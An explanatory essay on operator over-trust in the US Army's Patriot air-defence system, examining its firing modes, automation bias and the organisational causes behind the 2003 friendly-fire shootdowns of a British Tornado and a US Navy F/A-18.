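# Over-trust in automated weapons and its organisational causes

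## How automated air defence works and what over-trust means

Over-trust in an automated weapon means relying on it more than its reliability in the current situation warrants. This is a particular danger in air defence, where computers have for decades identified and ranked targets faster than people can, and a crew that accepts a computer's error may shoot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft. Fratricide, or friendly fire, is an attack on one's own or allied forces. The central case is Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

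After such an accident, people tend to blame the operator or the software. But the army bought the software, wrote the rules for its use, trained the crew and taught them how much to trust the display. The organisational factors in over-trust are doctrine, rules, training, staffing, testing, incentives and culture. Understanding where they act requires knowing what happens between the first radar echo and a missile launch.

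### One engagement, from radar to missile

A Patriot battery has one radar, one control station and up to eight launchers, and up to six batteries make up a battalion. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual from the system's early years, sets out the engagement sequence in detail. The Army has since upgraded Patriot several times, mainly to engage ballistic missiles, but its later manuals describe the same broad sequence.

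Suppose a jet enters the battery's sector. Software steers the radar's beam electronically, so the flat antenna does not rotate. Once the echo holds steady, the computer keeps a track, its record of one object followed by radar, and sends it to battalion headquarters. A computer there compares the track with those from other batteries, neighbouring battalions and the brigade above. If one matches, the battery receives any identity and history the other units have already recorded for that object.

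The decision cycle begins with classifying and identifying an object, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. Classification determines what the object is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself. Identification determines whose it is.

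The battery can send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers with a code. A valid reply in the secure military mode makes the track a "true friend", a label that operators can remove but cannot assign manually. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since its equipment may have failed. If a track has no valid secure reply, the computer calculates a score by comparing its position, speed, IFF response and any jamming with criteria that the crew or the battalion entered beforehand. It adds points for friendly signs, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, and subtracts them for hostile ones, such as entering prohibited airspace. Every few seconds it totals the points and labels the track friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The point values differ for peacetime, heightened alert and war. A friendly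 pilot whose transponder has failed and who strays out of the corridor can therefore lose points just as an enemy would.

Whether the crew may fire depends also on the weapons control status in force. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) lists three:

- **Weapons hold:** no shots except in self-defence or when a formal order arrives.
- **Weapons tight:** the crew may also attack tracks that carry the label "hostile".
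- **Weapons free:** every track is open to attack unless it has a positive identification as a friend.

Even under weapons hold, the strictest weapons control status, a crew may fire in self-defence. If the software misclassifies a friendly jet as an anti-radiation missile, the crew appears to be under attack, and the self-defence exception allows them to fire at the jet.

The software then ranks eligible targets by threat and places them in a "to-be-engaged queue", which both of the battery's consoles display. When a person or the computer gives the order to engage, a launcher fires a missile, and the radar picks it up and guides it towards the target. The older missiles explode near the target. According to the Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, the newer PAC-3 carries its own accurate seeker and destroys the target by hitting it.

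The operator can still stop a missile after launch. There are three override buttons for an individual target. "Hold fire" destroys a missile already in flight, "cease fire" lets it continue, and "engage hold" blocks automatic launches against the target. Switching off the radar also destroys missiles in flight, but the operator then loses every track on the screen.

### Who decides, and what they can see

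The battery's engagement control station is a sealed shelter on a truck, and the only part of the battery staffed during a battle. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes its usual crew of three. The tactical control officer, typically a lieutenant or warrant officer, makes most firing decisions, protects friendly aircraft in the sector and talks to battalion. The tactical control assistant, normally a sergeant, switches launchers from "standby" to "operate" and presses "engage". A communications operator handles reports and keeps the log. But the researchers also saw junior specialists in the assistant's seat, and in one unit a private routinely filled it.

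Crew members see aircraft only as symbols for friendly, unknown and hostile tracks. They can call up a target's altitude, threat level, data file and flight path history, and send a new IFF query. Without outside help, they have little else for checking the computer's judgement.

At battalion headquarters, a tactical director and an assistant sit at two similar consoles in a separate shelter called the information and coordination central. A panel between them displays the status of every battery. Battalion has no radar, so it builds its picture from reports by the batteries, neighbouring units and higher headquarters. This gives it a wider view, but it also means that when two units report different identities for one track and the computer cannot reconcile them, an alert appears and the director has to choose.

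A battery can also lose this help. The U.S. Army provided for batteries operating with only a voice link to higher authority, or with no link at all. Such a crew may be tracking an aircraft that another unit has already identified as friendly, and have no way to find out.

### The two firing modes

Patriot can fire in semi-automatic or automatic mode. The operators select the mode according to their unit's standing procedures.

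| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Work of the software | Tracks, identifies and ranks targets | Does the same, then fires on eligible targets in the queue |
| For a missile to leave | An operator must select the target and press "engage" | No one need act, provided a launcher is set to "operate" |
| To prevent a launch | The operator need do nothing | An operator must step in, for example with "engage hold" |
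| To stop a missile in flight | An operator presses "hold fire" | An operator presses "hold fire" |
| If the crew freezes | No shot | A shot |

Hawley describes the human in semi-automatic mode as "in the loop". In automatic mode, the human is "on the loop", monitoring an automated process and intervening when it goes wrong, which engineers call supervisory control. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode is that it has few points at which an operator can influence an engagement short of stopping it.

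The mode names refer only to firing. Identification is set separately, and the U.S. Army preferred to leave it on automatic because it held that the computer identified tracks faster and more consistently than people did when units set the criteria properly. A crew in semi-automatic mode therefore usually relies on the software's identification when deciding whether to fire. If the operator presses "engage" for whatever is at the top of the queue, the human step adds little but delay. Hawley goes further, arguing that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

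### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking the available evidence oneself. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds.

An operator makes an error of commission by following a wrong output. The Tornado case seems to be a clear example, because the system classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the crew engaged it. An operator who watches a wrong engagement proceed in automatic mode also makes this error, even without taking any action, because the operator has accepted the system's output.

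An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it. Patriot's early design offers a plausible example. A battery operator could switch off long-range search, but the sector boundary on the battalion's main display did not change. An alert appeared when the search was switched off, and a separate status table showed the true coverage. A tactical director who forgot the alert, never opened the table and assumed that an empty screen meant no aircraft were present would let a bomber through. A missing alert can also contribute to a wrongful shot. The identity-conflict alert appears only when two units identify the same track differently. If only one battery holds the track, no alert will appear, and a director may wrongly take its absence as confirmation of the identification.

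"Complacency" is better reserved for a gradual loss of vigilance, though people often use it to mean over-trust. Hawley traces it to long periods in which the system works well, after which operators stop making checks they once made. Complacency may not lead to an error for years if the machine happens to be right, and a crew with only seconds to act may accept a false classification even when it is alert.

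Unchecked reliance on automation can be justified. A ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too brief for people to work through by hand, so a crew has good reason to let the computer handle the details. Whether such reliance is justified depends on how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Hawley learned from an engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a short-lived American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Its designers meant it for nuclear war, in which the tolerance for risk would have been very high. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, returning strike aircraft and radar clutter, where the same readiness to fire is much harder to justify.

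Under-trust, the opposite error, means rejecting or second-guessing a system more than its reliability warrants. Hawley's example is a mass missile attack in which operators supervise the system so closely that they hold it back and are overwhelmed. Graves and colleagues judge that losing a friendly aircrew, though terrible, is far less serious than letting a weapon of mass destruction reach a city or a troop concentration. They also noted in 2017 that there was no example in recent American combat of a crew's decision letting a hostile system through. Armies therefore weigh the danger of shooting down friendly aircraft, which they have experienced, against the larger danger of letting an attack through, which they mostly have not. Any remedy for over-trust has to take into account its effect on that second risk.

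### When a wrongful shot counts as over-trust

A wrongful shot is not by itself proof of over-trust. Three things must be true:

1. The machine was wrong, in what it put forward or in what it failed to flag.
2. Evidence against it was within the operator's reach.
3. The operator did not use that evidence.

Suppose the same jet is friendly but labelled "hostile". Its flight-path history shows a steady descent towards a friendly airfield, and a neighbouring battery has identified it as friendly. If the officer checks neither and orders the shot, all three conditions for over-trust hold. If instead the link to battalion is down, the transponder is broken, and the pilot flies a path no different from an attacker's, the officer has no evidence against the label. The fault then lies with the transponder, the communications, the identification criteria, or the planners who routed the aircraft past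 the battery. If the officer studies the flight path but misreads it, that is an error of judgement which a less trusting officer might also have made.

Evidence is "within reach" only if the crew could have obtained it in the time they had. A crew has time for a four-second query about a distant aircraft but may not have time for one about a missile that is about to arrive. Investigators, who have recordings and months to study them, will find evidence that no one in the shelter could have assembled, so most disputes over particular cases will be about this second condition. The test also misses operators who never check a system that happens to be right. They rely on it too much but leave no accident to examine, so case histories will undercount the habit. This is one reason to want experiments as well.

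### Three levels of cause

Kahn and colleagues look for the causes of automation bias at three levels. The user level covers a person's knowledge, experience and confidence in the machine and in themselves, which they illustrate with Tesla drivers. The technical design level covers how the system is built, its interface and the feedback it gives, which they illustrate with Airbus and Boeing cockpits. The organisational level covers training, procedures and policy. Here they compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's similar Aegis system, which the Navy operates with more emphasis on human decisions.

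The framework sorts causes by level but does not measure how much each level contributes, and in a military unit the levels overlap. A Tesla driver buys the car, takes no exam on its software and learns its limits on the road, whereas a Patriot operator gets nearly all knowledge of the system from the Army, which also decides who sits at the console and when they are ready. The Army shapes the design too. Contractors write the code, but the Army sets the requirements and accepts the product, and its units choose the firing mode, the identification criteria and the set of point values. The evidence available to a crew also depends on which communications links and displays the Army has paid for. What looks like one operator's credulity, or one screen's poor layout, may therefore have begun with a decision made years earlier and far from the battery.

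This has limits. Kahn and colleagues treat time pressure, workload and stress as features of the task, outside the scope of their paper, but these matter a great deal in air defence. An army can change shift lengths and rules of engagement (the orders stating when and at what a unit may fire), but not the speed of an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley also doubts that any training will make people good at watching a reliable machine for hours and stepping in at the right moment.

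## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, though crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The United States sent up to 40 batteries, and four allies sent another 22. Over about 30 days, they engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they protected. In the same weeks, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft, and an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar.

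### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry. Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground crew had tested its IFF transponder before engine start, and the aircrew noted on the way home that the switches were in the right positions. At 02:48 local time on 23 March (22 March in London), the pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet, killing both men aboard instantly.

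The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. The Tornado's descent matched the computer's profile for an anti-radiation missile, and the display showed one coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The track now met all the classification criteria, the rules of engagement allowed self-defence, and the crew fired.

The board named eight contributory factors and did not rank them.

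| Contributory factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Criteria based on the known Iraqi threat would have been much narrower. |
| Rules of engagement | The rules were too weak to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a misclassified friendly aircraft. |
| Firing doctrine and training | The Army trained crews to fire early and trust the system. This crew had practised on generic threats, with little on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. |
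| Autonomous operation | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture. |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had no codes loaded for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. |
| The Tornado's IFF | The transponder had a fault unknown to the aircrew. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted signal, would have prevented the engagement. |
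| Routing and airspace control | The return procedures did not allow for the positions of the batteries and the reach of their missiles. |
| Orders and instructions | The guidance for aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading. |

Only the third factor directly concerns trust in the machine. Most of the others concern information that never reached the people who needed it. For example, coalition planners had a procedure for aircraft with a failed transponder, but the Tornado's crew had no reason to use it because some power failures in the equipment did not trigger a cockpit warning. The board thought a power failure was the most likely reason the transponder did not respond.

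That finding is in some tension with the one about Mode 1. UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004), a news agency report on the inquiry, describes a complete power failure. If that is right, the transponder probably could not have answered in Mode 1 either, and loading the codes would not have saved this aircraft. The board held only that the missing codes made the accident more likely.

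US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a simpler explanation. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that its investigators attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, found no negligence by the Patriot crew and disciplined no one. Both inquiries found that the crew had followed the rules, but the British board also found fault with the rules themselves.

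### Disputed details of the Tornado engagement

The sources differ widely on how long the crew had to decide. The board put it at about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than ten seconds. The board's figure is better supported. The board had the Tornado's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. Hawley's team had read the American inquiries, but Hawley cites no source for the figure and offers it as an example of a ballistic missile timeline, although the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time from the first warning to the predicted impact and the time from the final classification to the launch, but neither the board nor Hawley says so.

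It is also unclear from public documents whether a person or the computer fired. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew had to decide whether to engage and launched the missile, which sounds like semi-automatic mode. Hawley, in 2017, blames both shootdowns on the Army's use of automatic mode and implies that batteries were already in that mode when the Tornado was lost. The Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol "largely automatic" but does not give the setting at this battery. The accounts may be reconcilable if the mode differed by type of target. Hawley describes the batteries in the later F/A-18 case as being in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which would still allow a human decision on an anti-radiation missile.

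The word "autonomous" has added to the confusion. In the British summary, it describes a battery working without a direct connection to its headquarters. The battery in this case reached its battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. Flight International (2004) reported that the system "was operating in autonomous mode", which a reader could easily take to mean that the computer fired on its own. The magazine also called the operators newly trained, but the board found that they were fully trained, though their course had prepared them for the wrong things.

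### The F-16

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one, according to Central Command's statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The crew that shot down the Tornado a day earlier had thought they were defending themselves against an anti-radiation missile.

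It is uncertain whether the pilot knew what he was shooting at. The Defense Science Board states that the target was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, said the pilot may have thought so but had done the right thing in any case. By then Patriot radars were alarming many allied aircrews. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes Lambeth, a historian of the air campaign, who describes pilots manoeuvring hard and calling airborne controllers to get a battery to break its lock.

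The Patriot crew did not fire, and nothing public shows why the radar had locked on, so the incident is weak evidence about over-trust. It does show how little the two services knew about each other's positions and intentions.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado loss, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on "standby", so the computer could select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This restored a human decision, but the last human act before firing was to ready a launcher, not to approve a particular target. Once a launcher was ready, the computer fired at any eligible target.

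Just after midnight on 2 April, two Navy F/A-18 Hornets were flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq, when a ballistic missile track appeared on Patriot screens. According to Central Command's summary of its investigation, as reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each report of a missile made the operators more confident in the other reports. One battery reported a missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, detected an apparent missile and calculated that it was heading for the battery and the unit the battery was defending.

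The tactical director at battalion then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director meant only to prepare. He either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. The launcher fired two of the newer PAC-3 missiles, which killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the Hornets.

Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, gives a similar sequence. Riggs, a television reporter, had lived with the battalion during the war and later reconstructed the night's events from unnamed Army sources. They told him that the crew could have opened a page of data on the target's speed, but that the missiles launched before anyone could check it. In Central Command's version, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. A summary might well shorten "bring your launchers to ready" to an order to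 launch, since the effect was the same, but the difference determines whether the director made a firing decision at all. Recordings would have helped to settle this, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

Accounts of the aftermath also conflict. According to Hawley, an Army board of inquiry recommended that a general reprimand the director for failing to terminate the engagement, on the grounds that there was enough evidence to do so after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and a plain case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do and doubted the system no more than their commanders did. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true if senior officers rejected the board's recommendation, but neither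 source says that they did.

### What "18 per cent" measures

US Patriot units engaged eleven targets in the war, nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft. Hawley therefore gives a fratricide rate of 18 per cent, which is the share of Patriot's targets that were friendly. This is easily mistaken for the chance that Patriot would shoot at a friendly aircraft, which was far smaller. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

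The 18 per cent depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Iraq had fired 90 instead of nine, with the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 2 in 92, or about 2 per cent, with crews and software no better than before. Conversely, a system that wrongly engaged only one sortie in 10,000 would have shot down about four aircraft in this war, and friendly aircraft would have made up nearly a third of its targets. The Defense Science Board similarly notes that batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even very improbable failures could kill someone. The rate per sortie is also an imperfect measure, because many flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several.

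Neither number measures over-trust. Measuring it would require knowing how many wrong classifications crews faced and how many they acted on. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the deployment. Some must have vanished before anyone could shoot, and others may never have qualified as targets, but crews certainly rejected some. About 100 miles south of the battery that killed White, another crew saw the second Hornet's symbol change from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". They had orders to launch but waited to look at the flight data. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's aircraft had lost contact with battalion and had authority to fire when fifteen missile tracks appeared at once. Its officers did not trust the display and held their fire. These crews did not show the "absolute trust in automation" that the general who commissioned Hawley's study attributed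 to Patriot operators.

### Ghosts from neighbouring radars

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a long-standing critic of Patriot, proposed a physical cause for the false tracks. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its pulse takes to reach the object and return. The slides for Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* show two similar radars in the same operating mode illuminating one aircraft. The first radar receives its own echo and then, slightly later, a reflection of the second radar's pulse. If it processes the later reflection as an echo of its own pulse, it registers a false second object farther away in the same direction.

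Postol's example uses a delay of 0.1 millisecond. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so the ghost appears about 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. Because the radar points upwards, the ghost also appears higher than the aircraft. Postol calculated that, for certain aircraft altitudes and distances between the radars, the ghost's apparent height, speed and rate of descent would closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile such as Iraq's Al-Samoud.

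The title reflects the limits of Postol's evidence. He estimated the batteries' positions from a slide in an Army briefing and had no radar recordings. But Hawley also attributes the false track in the F/A-18 case to electromagnetic interference, though he doesn't say where the interference came from. In *Preventing "Fratricide"* (MIT Technology Review, 2005), John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, said the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together.

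The idea would also reconcile conflicting accounts of what the radar detected that night. Central Command concluded that operators mistook the Hornet for a missile. Hawley's 2007 report likewise states that the system misclassified the aircraft, but in 2017 Hawley wrote that the track was false and that the PAC-3, with no missile at the predicted location, used its own seeker and found the Hornet. If the false track came from the Hornet's reflection, the aircraft would have been on the line between the radar and the false target, in the interceptor's path. Riggs's sources recalled two objects on the battalion's screen, a missile and an unknown, which is consistent with this explanation. The second Hornet's change of symbol is less consistent with it, because an existing track seems to have received a new label.

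Postol's mechanism is not needed to explain the loss of the Tornado, because the RAF board found that the aircraft's own descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. In Dawn's *Pentagon accused of cover up over downing of UK plane*, Postol called every claim in the Pentagon's version of that loss false. His broader complaint was that interceptors should not have been able to lock on to aircraft so far from the expected path, which points to a fault in the missiles that more sceptical operators could not have corrected.

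Interference can explain why the computer was wrong but not why people believed it, though their belief is more reasonable given that a convincing false track moves like a missile. Interference also undermines the reassurance that the operators took from one another. Two batteries with the same radar and software can make the same mistake under the same interference. Their agreement is then little stronger evidence than one report, which nobody in the shelters had an easy way to know.

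### Did the crews over-trust the system?

The Patriot system was wrong in both shootdowns, which meets one of the three conditions for over-trust. It is much harder to establish the other two, that evidence against the system was available to the operator and that the operator did not use it.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did check by querying the aircraft, but they got no reply, which under the computer's criteria counted towards classifying it as hostile. Mode 1 was unavailable, and they could get the wider air picture only through another battery's radio. Their remaining grounds for doubt were their general knowledge of the war and whatever they could learn by waiting. The Los Angeles Times noted that no Iraqi aircraft flew at any point in the war, which made an air-launched anti-radiation missile unlikely, but the crew could hardly have been sure of this in the first days,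 and their training had not covered the Iraqi threat. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They could perhaps have watched the track for longer if they had a minute to decide, at the risk of losing the radar and their lives if the missile was real, but not if they had only ten seconds. It is therefore plausible but unproven that this crew over-trusted the system. The case is stronger against the organisation that gave them very broad criteria and taught them to rely on the result.

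Whether the F/A-18 shootdown involved over-trust depends on what the director meant to order. If he meant to order a launch because several units agreed on the track, and did not look at the speed data, his conduct comes close to over-trust. The data might not have helped him, though, because a ghost of the kind Postol describes would have shown the speed of a missile. The crew to the south did find reason to hold fire in similar data, but they were farther from the threat and had more time to look. If the director meant only to get ready, as Hawley says, he was trying to keep the decision open, and his mistake concerned the firing mode, an error engineers call mode confusion. A sceptical officer who had forgotten the setting could have given the same order.

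The commanders' decision is easier to judge than the director's because they had days to consider the evidence, not seconds. They had lost a Tornado ten days earlier and false tracks were appearing on their screens, yet they left the batteries in automatic mode and relied on the launcher switch as a safeguard.

### The Army Research Laboratory's explanation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how his branch had got into this position. He was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among operators, and the work became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley and colleagues spent that summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. They briefed Vane in October. Hawley sets out the result as a chain of causes:

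1. Designers automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operators, without establishing what that remainder was or whether people could do it.
2. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Upgrades did not fully cure the fault, and word of it did not get into training or procedures.
3. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged a culture of faith in the system.
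4. Training consisted largely of drills, and crews who performed them well believed themselves ready for combat.
5. The Army's posting practices put inexperienced people in key seats at battery and battalion.
6. Operators came to accept the computer's judgement without question, and in 2003 they fired on friendly aircraft.

According to Hawley, the unacknowledged software faults and the faith in technology made the effects of careless automation worse. Drill-based training then deepened the misplaced trust, and posting inexperienced people did further harm. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, because the failures stemmed from decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years before.

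This account of why such an accident was likely is persuasive, and evidence from outside the laboratory supports it. The RAF board and the Defense Science Board both found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system, and similar fratricides occurred in the Army's 2006 trials of new Patriot software. But the team worked backwards from two known disasters, and Vane had named excessive trust as the problem before they began. They did not compare the batteries that fired with those that held their fire, although all came from the same Army system of design, training and staffing. The chain therefore does not explain why one crew fired and another waited. Time and distance from the apparent threat may account for much of that difference.

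It also has little room for the broken transponder, the missing radio equipment or the route past the batteries. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at MIT, is better suited to them. It applies a method by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who supervised the work, to the Tornado loss and identifies control flaws in several areas. Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control. Each level of an organisation sets limits for the level below and needs feedback from it, and each controller, human or computer, acts on a model of the process it controls. Accidents tend to happen when the model no longer matches the process. In these terms, the crew's model represented a descending jet as a missile, and the link that might have corrected it had not arrived from the United States. The planners' model of a safe route home left out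 the Patriots' range. However, McCarthy's account of the events follows the Ministry of Defence's, so it is not an independent check on the facts.

There are few independent checks on this account. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, as are the Army board reports from which Hawley quotes some of the most damaging phrases about training and trust, so outsiders cannot read those phrases in context. The British and American inquiries into the Tornado shootdown shared information, so their findings are not fully independent. Most of the public information about the Patriot organisation's inner workings comes from Hawley and a few colleagues, who knew the system extremely well and had been warning the Army about its automatic mode since 1992.

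## Known faults that did not reach the crews

Operational tests before 2003 showed that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified tracks. Crews nonetheless went to Iraq believing that the software would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army failed to pass on the warning, partly because Patriot's designers had given little thought to what operators would have to do, and partly because the Army had no dependable way to act on what its tests showed about crews.

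### Undisciplined automation

Hawley uses the term "undisciplined automation" for the design habit behind Patriot, in which designers automate functions, and users put them into service, without due regard for the effect on human performance. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces this habit to a long argument among engineers over which jobs to give people and which to give machines. In 1951 Paul Fitts advised giving each the jobs it did better. Under a later rule, "let the machine do it", designers give the machine every job it can manage and leave the operator with whatever is too hard or too expensive to automate.

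Nobody designs the work left over for the operator, and it often makes a bad job. It may be too heavy or, worse, too light, since even motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Or it may consist of unrelated tasks that do not let the operator work out what the machine is doing. Hawley and colleagues add that to notice a machine has gone wrong, a person must know what it should have done. If designers can specify that completely, a computer can act on it faster than a person. People are therefore most useful in ambiguous cases, which demand the most expertise.

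Patriot's designers and testers left this remainder undefined and also paid little attention to how reliable the crew and the machine would be together. If the software misclassified ten friendly aircraft during a war, crews using that same software could shoot down one of them or nine, depending on how many of the errors they caught.

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a person has to act before a missile is launched. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, doubted that this was much of a safeguard, because operators made keyboard entries and threw switches in response to the computer's decisions. He compared this to the log entries that some designers had required of people monitoring machines, in the hope of keeping them alert. The monitors could fill in the log without taking in what it meant.

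### A firing mode made for nuclear war

Patriot's automatic firing logic came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system whose computer ran the battle almost on its own once someone gave the go-ahead. Almost nothing friendly flies at the edge of space, so a fast object arriving there during a nuclear attack is very probably a warhead, and failing to fire could mean losing a city. In Patriot's airspace most objects may be friendly, and there is usually more time to check an aircraft than a warhead. A rule of firing on whatever meets the criteria is therefore much more dangerous for Patriot than for Safeguard, even if the sensors are equally good.

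Hawley describes Patriot's engagement logic as "brittle", meaning that it handled clear cases well but was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous ones. Operators were supposed to deal with the ambiguous cases, but as Hawley noted in 1994, much of the logic was fixed in the software and not apparent to them.

The Army at first took the difference between the two systems seriously. Some of its people wanted automatic to be the preferred mode, but Hawley worked on studies before Patriot entered service in January 1984 which suggested that the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. The Army's first guidance to units was not to use it. The mode stayed in the system because it was available from Safeguard and might prove useful in some Cold War emergency. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which left too little time for human control of each step,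 and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, again because of problems with track classification and identification.

The Tornado was misclassified because the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad. The Safeguard inheritance, a claim based on one engineer's remark to Hawley, does not account for that error, but it explains why there were so few checks between a wrong classification and a launch.

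### Where the test findings went

Hawley reviewed Patriot's human-factors assessments and test reports dating back to the mid-1980s. He gives no dates or error rates for the misclassifications, so outsiders cannot tell how common they were. Software upgrades dealt with only part of the problem. Developers kept looking for technical fixes, such as artificial intelligence and ways to recognise an aircraft without its cooperation.

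In the meantime, the Army assumed that operators would compensate for the known errors, but no one tested this assumption. To compensate, operators needed to know which tracks to doubt, yet the Army did not add the finding to their training, tactical manuals or units' standing procedures.

Hawley does not settle whether users never heard of the problem or heard and did little about it. If they never heard, the crews' trust was reasonable given what they knew. But he writes that the user community, which included trainers and the people who set requirements as well as the units, went along with the developers' lack of urgency after 1991. This suggests that at least some people in that community knew.

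The way the Army classified test results made such a loss likely. It counted soldiers' performance as a "supportability" issue rather than as part of the system's performance. Evaluators relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews, though operators who do not understand a new function cannot report what they are missing. Specialists in MANPRINT, the Army's human-factors programme, concentrated on controls, displays and symbols, and worked in much the same way after upgrades had changed the operators' job to monitoring the system. When crews performed badly in tests, this was usually called an isolated training issue that schools or units could fix later, but mostly nobody fixed it.

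If a test reveals faulty equipment, the programme manager must produce a "get well" plan before the Army will release the equipment, and an independent evaluator tracks progress on the plan. If a test reveals poor training, the evaluator can tell the commands responsible but cannot require a plan or even a reply. Hawley describes these rules as his team encountered them in 2006. If the same rules applied earlier, calling a design fault a training problem meant that no office was required to respond to it.

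It was also hard to prove the label wrong. Test crews often arrived badly prepared, and when such a crew engages the wrong track, evaluators cannot easily tell whether the software or the operators were at fault. Flight tests are little help, because they show whether a missile can hit its target, not whether the system can pick that target out from among many. In the five flight tests of fiscal year 2005, Patriot faced only one or two targets at a time. That year, two years after the shootdowns, the Pentagon's testing office wrote in *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)* that judging a whole battalion required simulators with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. It recommended fielding one or two more of these simulators as soon as possible.

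An Army manager responsible for Patriot later asked Hawley's team how 20 years of MANPRINT work had missed the crew problems of 2003. The team found that many of these problems had begun to appear in earlier test results, but the assessments never discussed the underlying causes, which were the operators' weakening control over the system and their need for much greater expertise. The Army therefore knew about the misclassifications, but its specialists had not worked out what they meant for the operators.

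### The warning of 1992

In 1992 Hawley was working on an automation project for the air defence community at Fort Bliss. After reading the research on people and automation, he concluded that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He urged system and training developers to be cautious but, by his account, did not persuade them. He then wrote a paper summarising the research and applying it to air defence, but did not publish it. The project ended late that year and he moved on.

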